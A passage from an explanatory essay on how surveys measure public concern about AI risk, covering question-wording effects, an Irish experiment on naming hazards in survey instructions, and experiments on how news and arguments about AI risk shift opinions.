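Gallup's question is a harsh test because AI competes with every other problem in the country. A fairer test is to ask people about extinction and see whether they mention AI unprompted. Rethink Priorities did this in Great Britain between July 31 and August 2, 2024, asking adults to type in the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years.

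The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and 1,452 passed the quality checks. The researchers had a language model sort the answers into categories and check its own sorting, then checked the results by hand. They weighted the sample to match the British adult population by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. Weighting removes only the most obvious biases of an opt-in sample.

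For comparison, an earlier YouGov poll from 2023 prompted people with a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Unprompted, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

About 9% of Britons named AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, slightly fewer than the 10% who named natural disasters. Smaller, earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory found similar shares with the same kind of question, 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. AI therefore comes to mind far less often than climate change or war, though often enough that extinction from AI is not a fringe idea.

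The share of people who named AI was nearly twice as high when it was on a list. This understates the difference, because nearly everybody in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each. With fewer answers per person, most causes should get a lower percentage on the list, and climate change, pandemics and asteroids all did. AI instead rose from roughly 3% of all typed answers to 8% or 9% of all picks. Nuclear war also rose, probably because many people in the open survey just wrote "war". If those answers are added to the nuclear ones, 75% of people in that survey mentioned some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction.

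The car mechanics in the fault-diagram experiment gave too little weight to causes that weren't on the diagram, and something similar may explain these results. Rethink Priorities suggested that people don't think of extinction from AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it. It also suggested that some people do think of it but are afraid of looking silly, and that seeing AI on a list reassures them that the answer is acceptable.

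There is a little evidence on whether people hide their concern for fear of looking silly. In a US poll the year before, Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate how many Americans would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, because people who hide their own opinion may still be honest about what others think. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while only 9% gave that answer for themselves. This fits with some people hiding their views, but they may just have guessed badly. The British respondents typed their answers into a web form, with nobody there to be embarrassed in front of, so it seems more likely that most of them just didn't think of AI.

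When people can give only three answers, one worry can also displace another. To the researchers' surprise, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't mentioned it. Reform voters were much less likely to write "climate change", which may have left them space for AI. In 2023, when Americans had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Republicans were again far less likely to choose climate change, so neither result is good evidence that the political right fears AI more.

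### One poll, several ways of asking

Rethink Priorities designed that 2023 American poll to repeat other pollsters' questions with different wording or answer options. It surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and statistically adjusted the results to represent the US population. The table compares the poll's results with the earlier ones.

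| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | YouGov: 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 28% worry a fair amount or more, in daily life, about AI's negative effects |
| Extinction from AI | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| Good or harm | Monmouth University: 9% more good, 46% equal, 41% more harm | 48% more good, 19% equal, 31% more harm |
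| A federal agency to regulate AI | Monmouth University: 55% for, 41% against | 70% for, 21% against |
| A pause in some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against | 51% for, 25% against |

The same respondents, using the same scale, were more than twice as likely to rate extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. An increase makes sense because the longer period includes the shorter one. YouGov's poll set no time limit, so its respondents may have been thinking centuries ahead.

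The different answer scales probably explain some of the remaining gap between 22% and 44%. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which suits people who think extinction is possible but improbable. In YouGov's poll, some people with the same opinion may have chosen "somewhat likely". Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. When another Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. The share counted as believing that AI could cause extinction could range from a small minority to nearly everyone, depending on the cutoff an analyst chooses.

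Concern about AI appeared lowest when people could choose only one cause of extinction. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and AI ranked below all four of the other specific threats on the list. Yet 22% of the same people had said that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Someone can take AI seriously and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction, so a headline could accurately report either figure.

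The effect of a middle option is harder to work out. In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected equal amounts of good and harm from AI. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, so people could choose a slight leaning, and the middle group shrank to 19%. The "more good" side grew from 9% to 48%, but the "more harm" side shrank by ten points. The extra answers alone should have made both sides grow, so something else must have affected the results too. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have alarmed people. Rethink Priorities' respondents came from a paid-survey website and may like technology more than the average American does, even after weighting.

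The 2026 surveys that Roser compared, by contrast, agree on which side is larger, whether or not they offer a middle option. Support for a pause in 2023 was also steady. When Rethink Priorities said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had called for one, and added that others disagreed, supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

The answers on everyday worry show most clearly that people can report concern when asked without worrying much day to day. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. That question covers far more than extinction, so YouGov's 46% shouldn't be read as nearly half the country regularly worrying about the end of humanity. However, Rethink Priorities didn't ask how much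 people worried about anything else, and perhaps just as many would say that they hardly ever worry about earthquakes or their cholesterol. The poll is also more than three years old, and many more Americans use AI now.

### Do pollsters create the concern they measure?

A sceptic could conclude that people aren't really worried about AI until a survey asks them about it. Rethink Priorities raised the possibility that some of its questions produced "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because they have been asked. The subject was new to most respondents, and people tend to answer questions out of politeness.

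However, Annenberg's repeat interviews found that people's views of AI are fairly steady, whereas wholly made-up answers should vary randomly. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and people may be less consistent on that.

Answers have also changed over time in ways that the question alone can't explain. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. If people became concerned only because YouGov had mentioned the end of humanity, liberals would have had no reason to react so much more strongly than they did three years earlier, so something outside the survey must have changed their minds. It could have been evidence about extinction, but some liberals may instead have grown hostile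 to technology companies, or to the government's handling of them, and used the question to say so.

People's answers to different questions are also consistent. In the April 2023 poll, those who worried more about AI, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely, were more likely to support a pause in research, as one would expect if they meant what they said. But a person with a vague dislike of AI would also agree with every gloomy statement about it, so the pattern shows only that people have an attitude to AI, not that they have considered each danger separately.

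People can have a real worry that they seldom think about. A father who hasn't thought about carbon monoxide for a year may still have an alarm in the hall, and if a pollster asked whether he was concerned about it poisoning his family, he'd say yes and mean it. People in the Irish survey seem to have felt much the same about electromagnetic fields. On this view, Gallup's question measures salience and Quinnipiac's measures concern, so there's no reason to expect their results to match.

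The reply is sound as far as it goes, but these polls can't separate people who were already worried from people who first considered the danger on the phone, because both say they are concerned. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether they had thought of the risk before, whether they would give the same answer a month later, and whether they had ever done anything about it. The British survey covers only the first of these. It suggests that most people had not thought of the risk before, or at least that it didn't come to mind when they tried to think of ways the world could end.

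The dangers people worry about in daily life also seem to differ from those in the headlines. In the April 2023 poll, everyday worry was linked much more strongly to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting human extinction. Rethink Priorities thought that losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, and that people may dwell on it more because they could do something about it, such as retrain. "More harm than good" also covers every complaint about AI, which would strengthen the link whatever people had in mind. Still, the result suggests that the few who bring up AI unprompted are more likely to be worried about work than about survival.

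A worry that people rarely think about can still matter later. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it was hard to tell from polls how much the decision would hurt Republicans in that year's elections. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Americans had argued about abortion for half a century by then and voters knew where each party stood. Many can't say which party they'd trust on AI, so it's much less clear whom they would blame. Jain acknowledges this uncertainty, saying that anyone who "knows" the political implications is lying.

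None of these polls can show how much concern the question itself adds, because everyone who reported concern about AI had just heard AI mentioned. To measure this, researchers have to draw only some participants' attention to a hazard, as in the experiment on survey instructions about electromagnetic fields.

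## Naming an unfamiliar hazard raises its perceived risk

Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency commissioned Shane Timmons, Alexandros Papadopoulos and Pete Lunn of the ESRI to measure how risky Irish people thought the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and phone masts were. Exposure in Irish public places is far below the recommended limits, and scientists have no good evidence that such weak fields harm anyone. Yet in a 2007 survey, about one in three Europeans said they were highly concerned. The researchers suspected that earlier pollsters had pushed up the figures just by telling respondents the topic.

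### The Irish experiment

*Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* tested this in September 2023 with 800 adults from online panels. Each person was randomly given one of three sets of instructions. The first mentioned only environmental risks in general. The second mentioned electromagnetic fields "and other" environmental risks. The third used the same wording but named carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that most Irish people already know about.

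The instructions for each task differed by only a few words. But according to the appendix, people in the two named-hazard groups first read that the researchers were specifically interested in their group's hazard, and had to write what they understood by the term. Explaining what an electromagnetic field is takes more thought than reading the words, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of merely mentioning a hazard.

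Everyone then divided an imaginary €100 million among four hazards, which always included electromagnetic fields. Afterwards they rated seven hazards from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to be exposed to harmful levels, how severe the effects would be, how negative each hazard made them feel, and how often they thought or talked about it in daily life.

The table shows the share of people who rated electromagnetic fields above the midpoint in the two named-hazard groups. The last column compares the group that read about fields with the neutral group. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the instructions had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

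| Rating of electromagnetic fields | Fields named | Carbon monoxide named | Fields named against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harmful exposure | 40.0% | 27.9% | Higher, p = 0.022 |
| Severity of effects | 44.0% | 35.5% | Not significant, p = 0.354 |
| Negative feelings | 45.2% | 37.4% | Not significant, p = 0.071 |
| How often people think of them | 15.7% | 10.6% | Not significant, p = 0.852 |

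All four gaps between the named-hazard groups were significant, but they are larger than the effect of naming fields alone because naming carbon monoxide had the opposite effect. Timmons and colleagues estimate that naming fields accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in rated likelihood, half in feelings, just over a third in severity and almost none in how often people thought about fields.

The result was clearer in the budget task, where people who had read about fields gave them 21.6% of the money, compared with 18.6% in the neutral group (p = 0.006) and 18.2% in the carbon monoxide group. Fields still didn't become a priority, since an even split would have given each hazard 25%.

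Compared with neutral instructions, naming fields significantly raised only their rated likelihood and their share of the budget. The researchers chose not to tighten their significance threshold to allow for running several tests. With the simplest correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by five, the number of comparisons with the neutral group, only the budget result would still be significant.

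Naming carbon monoxide didn't make people think it was more likely to harm them, more severe or more unpleasant, and its budget share barely changed (21.9% against 21.3%). Its average severity rating was already 6 out of 7, which left little room for a rise, but its likelihood rating was only 4.2 and could have risen more. People who had read about carbon monoxide reported thinking about it less often than the neutral group did. Having to define it may have made them notice how rarely they thought about it, but people who had to define electromagnetic fields showed no such drop.

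The carbon monoxide group also gave lower ratings to the other hazards, such as lead in drinking water and microplastics, especially for severity, feelings and how often they thought about the hazards. The researchers had no hypothesis about this in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm it. ESRI's *Survey instructions influence reported perceptions of environmental risks* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, reports that naming carbon monoxide raised its perceived risk too, but the results in the paper don't support that.

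The evidence that naming a hazard matters only when the hazard is unfamiliar is weaker than it looks, because Timmons and colleagues tested the effects of naming fields and carbon monoxide separately and didn't test the difference between them. The estimate for carbon monoxide is also rough, because only about half of the participants had it among their four budget options. Naming it could have changed its share by anything from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.7, a range that includes the rise of about 3 points for fields.

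### Familiarity or comparison

Timmons and colleagues offered two explanations for the different results but couldn't separate them. One is familiarity. Someone who knows almost nothing about electromagnetic fields may take the researchers' interest as a sign that the fields are harmful, whereas someone with a carbon monoxide alarm learns nothing new from seeing the gas mentioned.

The other explanation is that people use the named hazard as a reference point. After thinking about carbon monoxide, which can kill people in their sleep, they may find microplastics less alarming. Carbon monoxide was both more familiar and more frightening than electromagnetic fields, so either explanation could account for the results.

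Comparison between hazards explains the carbon monoxide group's ratings better than those of the group that read about fields. If people judge other hazards against the one named, naming a milder hazard should make the others seem riskier. Timmons and colleagues write in their discussion that this happened, but in their results naming fields had little effect on how people rated anything else. Comparison also doesn't easily explain why people who had read about fields rated the fields themselves as riskier.

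Researchers would need to vary familiarity and danger independently to separate the explanations. They could invent a chemical and mention it repeatedly over several weeks to a random half of the participants. Within each half, they could tell some people that it is deadly and others that it is a mild irritant, then name it in the survey instructions for only some of each group. If familiarity matters, naming the chemical should raise its risk rating mainly among people who had barely heard of it, whether or not they believed it was deadly. If comparison matters, naming it should lower the ratings of other hazards among people told it is deadly and raise them among people told it is mild, even if they had barely heard of it.

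### Hard-to-pronounce names

Timmons and colleagues drew on a small set of experiments with made-up names for the idea that people use familiarity to judge risk. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked 20 students to imagine reading food labels and to rate ten invented additives from very safe (1) to very harmful (7). All the names had 12 letters, but half were easy to say, such as Magnalroxate, and half were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. Additives with hard names received an average rating of 4.12, compared with 3.70 for those with easy names. In a repeat with 15 students, the gap was larger (4.76 against 3.68), and the students also thought the additives with hard names were newer.

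Song and Schwarz proposed that people mistake ease of reading for familiarity, and familiarity for safety. But people also tend to like things that are easy to read, and that alone could make those things seem safer. To test this second explanation, Song and Schwarz gave 35 students the names of amusement-park rides. Some students rated how likely the rides were to make them sick, and others rated how exciting the rides would be. Hard-to-read names raised both ratings by a point or more. If the students had disliked those names, they should have expected the rides to be duller.

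*If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017) reports Bahník and Vranka's attempts to reproduce these results, which Bahník describes in more detail in a doctoral dissertation. They succeeded with the original additive names but not with new ones. In one experiment, 572 people judged substances from a laboratory archive, with names drawn at random from the ten originals and 50 new names made by changing two letters in the names of real medicines. Among the substances with original names, people judged those with harder names to be more harmful. Among those with new names there was no clear link, and a further experiment in the Czech Republic had the same result. The difference between original and new names was not statistically significant in either experiment alone, but it was when the two were combined (p = 0.03).

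A simpler flaw in the ride experiment was that all of Song and Schwarz's hard names were longer than the easy ones. Bahník and Vranka tested 206 names on 950 people and found that longer names seemed riskier, but that ease of pronunciation made no difference once they accounted for length.

The Czech participants thought that substances with hard-to-pronounce names were newer, in both the old and new sets of names, but they didn't think those substances were more dangerous. This undermines Song and Schwarz's claim that things seem riskier when they seem new, which the familiarity explanation of the Irish results relies on. It also fits the 2013 hazard ratings, in which hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed, if anything, less risky.

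Some evidence still supports the idea. Dohle and Montoya (2017), in *The Dark Side of Fluency*, found that people thought drugs with easy-to-pronounce names were safer and chose higher doses of them, and *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* reports that people with such names seemed less dangerous. But a small set of names can have something else in common, as the rides did, and an unfamiliar name is a poor proxy for an unfamiliar technology.

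### News of precautions

Officials who worry about alarming the public often hope that visible safety measures will calm people. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this with 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. All of them read that the risks of "electrosmog", a popular name for electromagnetic fields, were debated and that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. Three-quarters also read about one of three precautions: advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, local communities' demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to tighten its limits tenfold in places where people spend a long time.

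People who had read about any of the precautions felt more threatened. The difference was statistically significant for the masts and the Swiss limits, and just short of significant for the advice on phones. Wiedemann and Schütz also told half of the participants that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough, but this had no detectable effect. People seem to have reacted more to somebody taking action than to a sentence about scientific doubt, although the researchers thought the sentence might have been too weak.

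In the Irish experiment, naming fields drew attention to them without giving new information. In Innsbruck, the comparison group had also just read about electrosmog, so greater attention to the subject can't fully explain the result. The precautions gave people a reason to worry, since authorities don't usually protect schools from something harmless.

A second, much smaller experiment in Innsbruck, with 84 participants, had weaker results. Some participants read that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. This group didn't feel significantly more threatened than the others, but they had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

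Later studies mostly agree that reading about precautions raises perceived risk, but only slightly. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the experiments and found average increases of 0.16 standard deviations for mobile phones and 0.17 for masts. This means the average person who has read about precautions sees more risk than about 56% of people who haven't.

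The largest recent test mostly failed to find the effect. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,448 people in Germany and Greece a basic text about phone radiation and health. About half also read six tips for reducing their exposure, such as keeping calls short. Germans who read the tips rated phones as more dangerous for someone who took no precautions than Germans who didn't read them (3.56 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale). They weren't significantly more worried, and none of the differences in Greece were significant. The tips didn't reduce trust in either country. The researchers suggested that advice people can follow themselves may be less alarming than measures taken by governments, which would help explain why the results differ from Innsbruck's.

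There is also some evidence that attention alone can raise perceived risk. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which people tended to see more risk after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even one with only technical information.

Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues tested whether precautionary advice affects people's symptoms as well as their answers on a questionnaire. They seated 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi transmitter and told them it was real. People who had just read official advice on avoiding Wi-Fi exposure reported no more symptoms than those who hadn't.

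### How often people think about a hazard

A person who gives a worried answer may forget about the subject as soon as the survey ends. The sociologist Michael Zwick distinguished "pervasive" risks, which people always see as risks, from "switching" risks, which bother them only after something external, such as a news report or a survey question, brings them up. In an earlier survey described by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 43% of respondents reported high concern about electromagnetic fields, but only 13% of all respondents were both highly concerned and considered the subject highly relevant to their daily lives.

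This is why Timmons and colleagues asked people how often they thought or talked about each hazard. They also asked whether people did anything to reduce their own exposure to electromagnetic fields, and 9.8% said yes. When the researchers used all four ratings to predict who said yes, the best predictor was how often people thought or talked about the fields, followed by how negative the fields made them feel. There was no clear evidence that rated likelihood or severity improved the prediction beyond these two.

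One explanation is that people must remember a risk when they have the chance to act on it. A woman who believes phone radiation is dangerous but never thinks of it at bedtime will leave her phone on the pillow. Behaviour could also affect thoughts, because moving a phone across the room every night reminds people why they do it. The survey can't separate these possibilities. It also relied on self-reports, and only about 80 respondents said they took any action.

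In the imaginary budget, how severe people thought the effects would be and how negative they felt were about twice as strongly related to the money they gave to fields as frequency of thought was, although the differences could be due to chance. These figures don't match the abstract, which describes frequency of thought as the best predictor of the budget choices too. The contrast with behaviour makes sense because the budget task put the hazard in front of people, so they didn't need to remember it.

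People who seldom think about a hazard don't seem to be easier to alarm. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues expected the safety tips to have more effect on people who seldom thought about phone radiation, but found no sign of this in either country. In Germany, the tips raised worry more among people who already thought about it often.

### What follows for polls about AI

The Irish experiment measures only how much announcing the hazard beforehand and having people explain it adds to their concern. It doesn't measure how much concern a survey question creates by itself, because every group had to rate electromagnetic fields, even the people given neutral instructions.

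Gaskell, Hohl and Gerber (2017) compared prompted and unprompted answers in *Do closed survey questions overestimate public perceptions of food risks?*, using a survey in which 26,961 Europeans first described their worries about food in their own words and then rated a list of risks. They concluded that the list may overstate concern, though people can also leave sincere worries out of an open answer.

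The Irish results give some reason to expect a survey introduced as being about AI to find more perceived risk than one about national problems in general, but they don't show how much more. The 12-point gap can't simply be subtracted from Quinnipiac's 73% for concern about human survival, because it was between the two named-hazard groups and concerned the likelihood of exposure to phone radiation. The rating closest to concern, negative feelings, also did not rise significantly above the neutral group's.

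It's also unclear whether AI counts as unfamiliar. Many Americans have used a chatbot, but probably few have spent much time thinking about how AI might cause human extinction. If the effect depends on familiarity, an introduction that mentions AI might change answers about chatbots only slightly and answers about extinction more.

This kind of bias couldn't easily explain changes in concern over time. If Pew introduces its survey the same way each time, the introduction should raise every result by a similar amount, so the jump between December 2022 and August 2023 would still need another explanation.

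Timmons and colleagues call the extra perceived risk artificial, which is reasonable for electromagnetic fields because the evidence suggests that most people have little to fear from them. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for the risk of extinction from AI, so someone who becomes more worried after thinking about it for a minute may be overreacting or may have been too relaxed before.

ESRI recommends that pollsters ask about many hazards together and avoid highlighting any one. That would help with AI, but it wouldn't make the answers neutral, since people who have just been thinking about nuclear war may find AI less frightening by comparison. A pollster could measure the effect of naming AI by telling a random half of respondents that the survey is about AI and the other half that it is about the country's problems, then asking everyone the same questions.

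Pollsters could also ask how often people think about the risks of AI. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in 2023, about worry in daily life. If concern about AI works like concern about phone radiation, the answers would predict who acts on their concern better than ratings of how likely or how bad a catastrophe is. But moving a phone away from the bed is a private habit, and nobody has shown that the answers also predict how people vote.

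## What happens when people read about AI risks

A news story about AI risk draws people's attention to the subject, as the survey instructions in the Irish experiment did, but it also gives them reasons to worry. Since 2022, researchers have been measuring how much difference those reasons make, almost always by asking for people's views in the same sitting as the reading.

Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know more about existential risks, ran one of the earliest studies of how people respond to material about AI risk. Its *Paper Summary* reports that in December 2022 it showed 500 American and Dutch people an article or video about the dangers of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023. Their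 concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on which of seven news items they saw.

Neither study had a comparison group. People who answer a question, watch a video about AI wiping out humanity, and then answer the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move. Only 50 people saw each item, so the studies are also a poor guide to which items worked best.

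### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments with comparison groups. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant saw either five headlines on one topic (existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits) or none.

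The participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions. None of these questions is about how worried people are, so the answers measure perceived risk rather than concern.

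The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the adjusted p-values correct for testing that many.

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
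| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. That is a real effect for five headlines, but on the ten-point scale the rise was only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it wasn't significant after the adjustment.

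People remained more worried about immediate harms throughout. In Study 3, even after reading the existential headlines, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they gave the two kinds of harm about the same score for impact, even though a disaster that ends humanity would matter more than a biased hiring program. Perhaps the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference, or perhaps people weren't picturing anything as final as extinction.

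### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that these warnings draw attention away from the harms AI is already causing, which suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. If it holds for individual readers, people who have just read about existential risk would take bias, misinformation and job losses less seriously.

One result in Study 2 was in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). They also rated those harms as somewhat more likely, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but that difference was well short of significance after adjustment.

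The fall in rated impact did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Rated impact rose by an estimated 0.11 points there, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with this result. The studies differed in that half the participants in Study 2 were British, and participants in that study rated one statement of each kind rather than all of them. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, but chance seems more likely. In Study 1, the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because bad news about one danger made the technology look worse in general.

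Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi adds that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" That seems right for the opinions of individual readers.

Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't answer all of the critics, though. People filling in rating scales can mark every danger as serious, but the critics are at least partly worried about newspapers and parliamentary committees, which have limited space and time. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank outcomes in the first two studies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. A harder test would be to make people divide a fixed budget between catastrophic and immediate risks, as the Irish researchers did with environmental hazards.

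### Articles for and against AI

In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, another read one of similar length about its risks, and a third read only the definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, public safety and schools. On schools, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each pupil, and the risks article warned that students might never learn to write.

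The table shows how each article changed people's answers, compared with the definition alone, on seven-point scales.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effects will be on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | not significant | +0.21 |
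| Belief that science can overcome almost any problem | not significant | −0.22 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | not significant | +0.31 |

The risks article had about twice as much effect as the benefits article on what people expected from AI. The benefits article made their expectations more favourable, even though it drew just as much attention to AI. Attention to a technology therefore doesn't always raise concern, and the effect depends on what the text says. Slovic and colleagues' warning about the nuclear engineer applies to attention to dangers specifically, because the engineer was listing them.

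The comparison with the third group, which had no article to read, is flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed impatient people from the two article groups but not from the third, which may partly explain why the third group had 1,330 people and the others had 829 and 877. If impatient people see AI differently, some of the measured effects are too large or too small. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids this problem, and they differed by 1.2 points on the first question.

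Opinions on regulation moved much less, possibly because most people already wanted it. The length of the text seems to matter too. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the hostile text was a single sentence that listed the end of humanity among AI's dangers. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among those who read nothing.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, reports an experiment on tone with 1,200 American participants, done for a master's degree at Oxford. Some participants read one of three articles explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One article focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised risk ratings the most. About 9% of its readers called the existential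 risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share calling it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. The frightening article was the most persuasive in favor of a six-month pause in some AI development. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. There was also only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have produced these results.

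*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, from an experiment mainly about the words people use for AI. To check that a single reading session could change people's minds at all, the researchers gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on severe AI risks, and analysed the 97 who passed a comprehension test. After reading, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong.

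Hou and colleagues' results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI. This is odd, given what people had just read, but the statements about control were different before and after the reading, which makes small changes hard to detect with 97 people. Views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little, if at all.

### Arguments and forecasts

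Texts that set out an argument have raised concern less than news stories have. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes what the organisation calls a casual poll of Americans. People estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, then estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%.

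One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. They may have been rating how true or well written the arguments were, or they may not have been reading very closely.

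The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the results suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts accept. That figure would reassure someone who had just typed an estimate of 24%.

Forecasts about jobs also had little effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment but hardly changed their support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income.

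Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, although the 2026 forecast should have worried people most if fear of an imminent threat were driving their answers. Menon and Zhang thought people might have found the 2060 forecast more believable. Zhang had found opinions similarly hard to change before. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports three earlier experiments in which making people more aware of automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

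### One victim or many

News reports about disasters often open with a single person, and some evidence suggests that this works for AI risks too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem.

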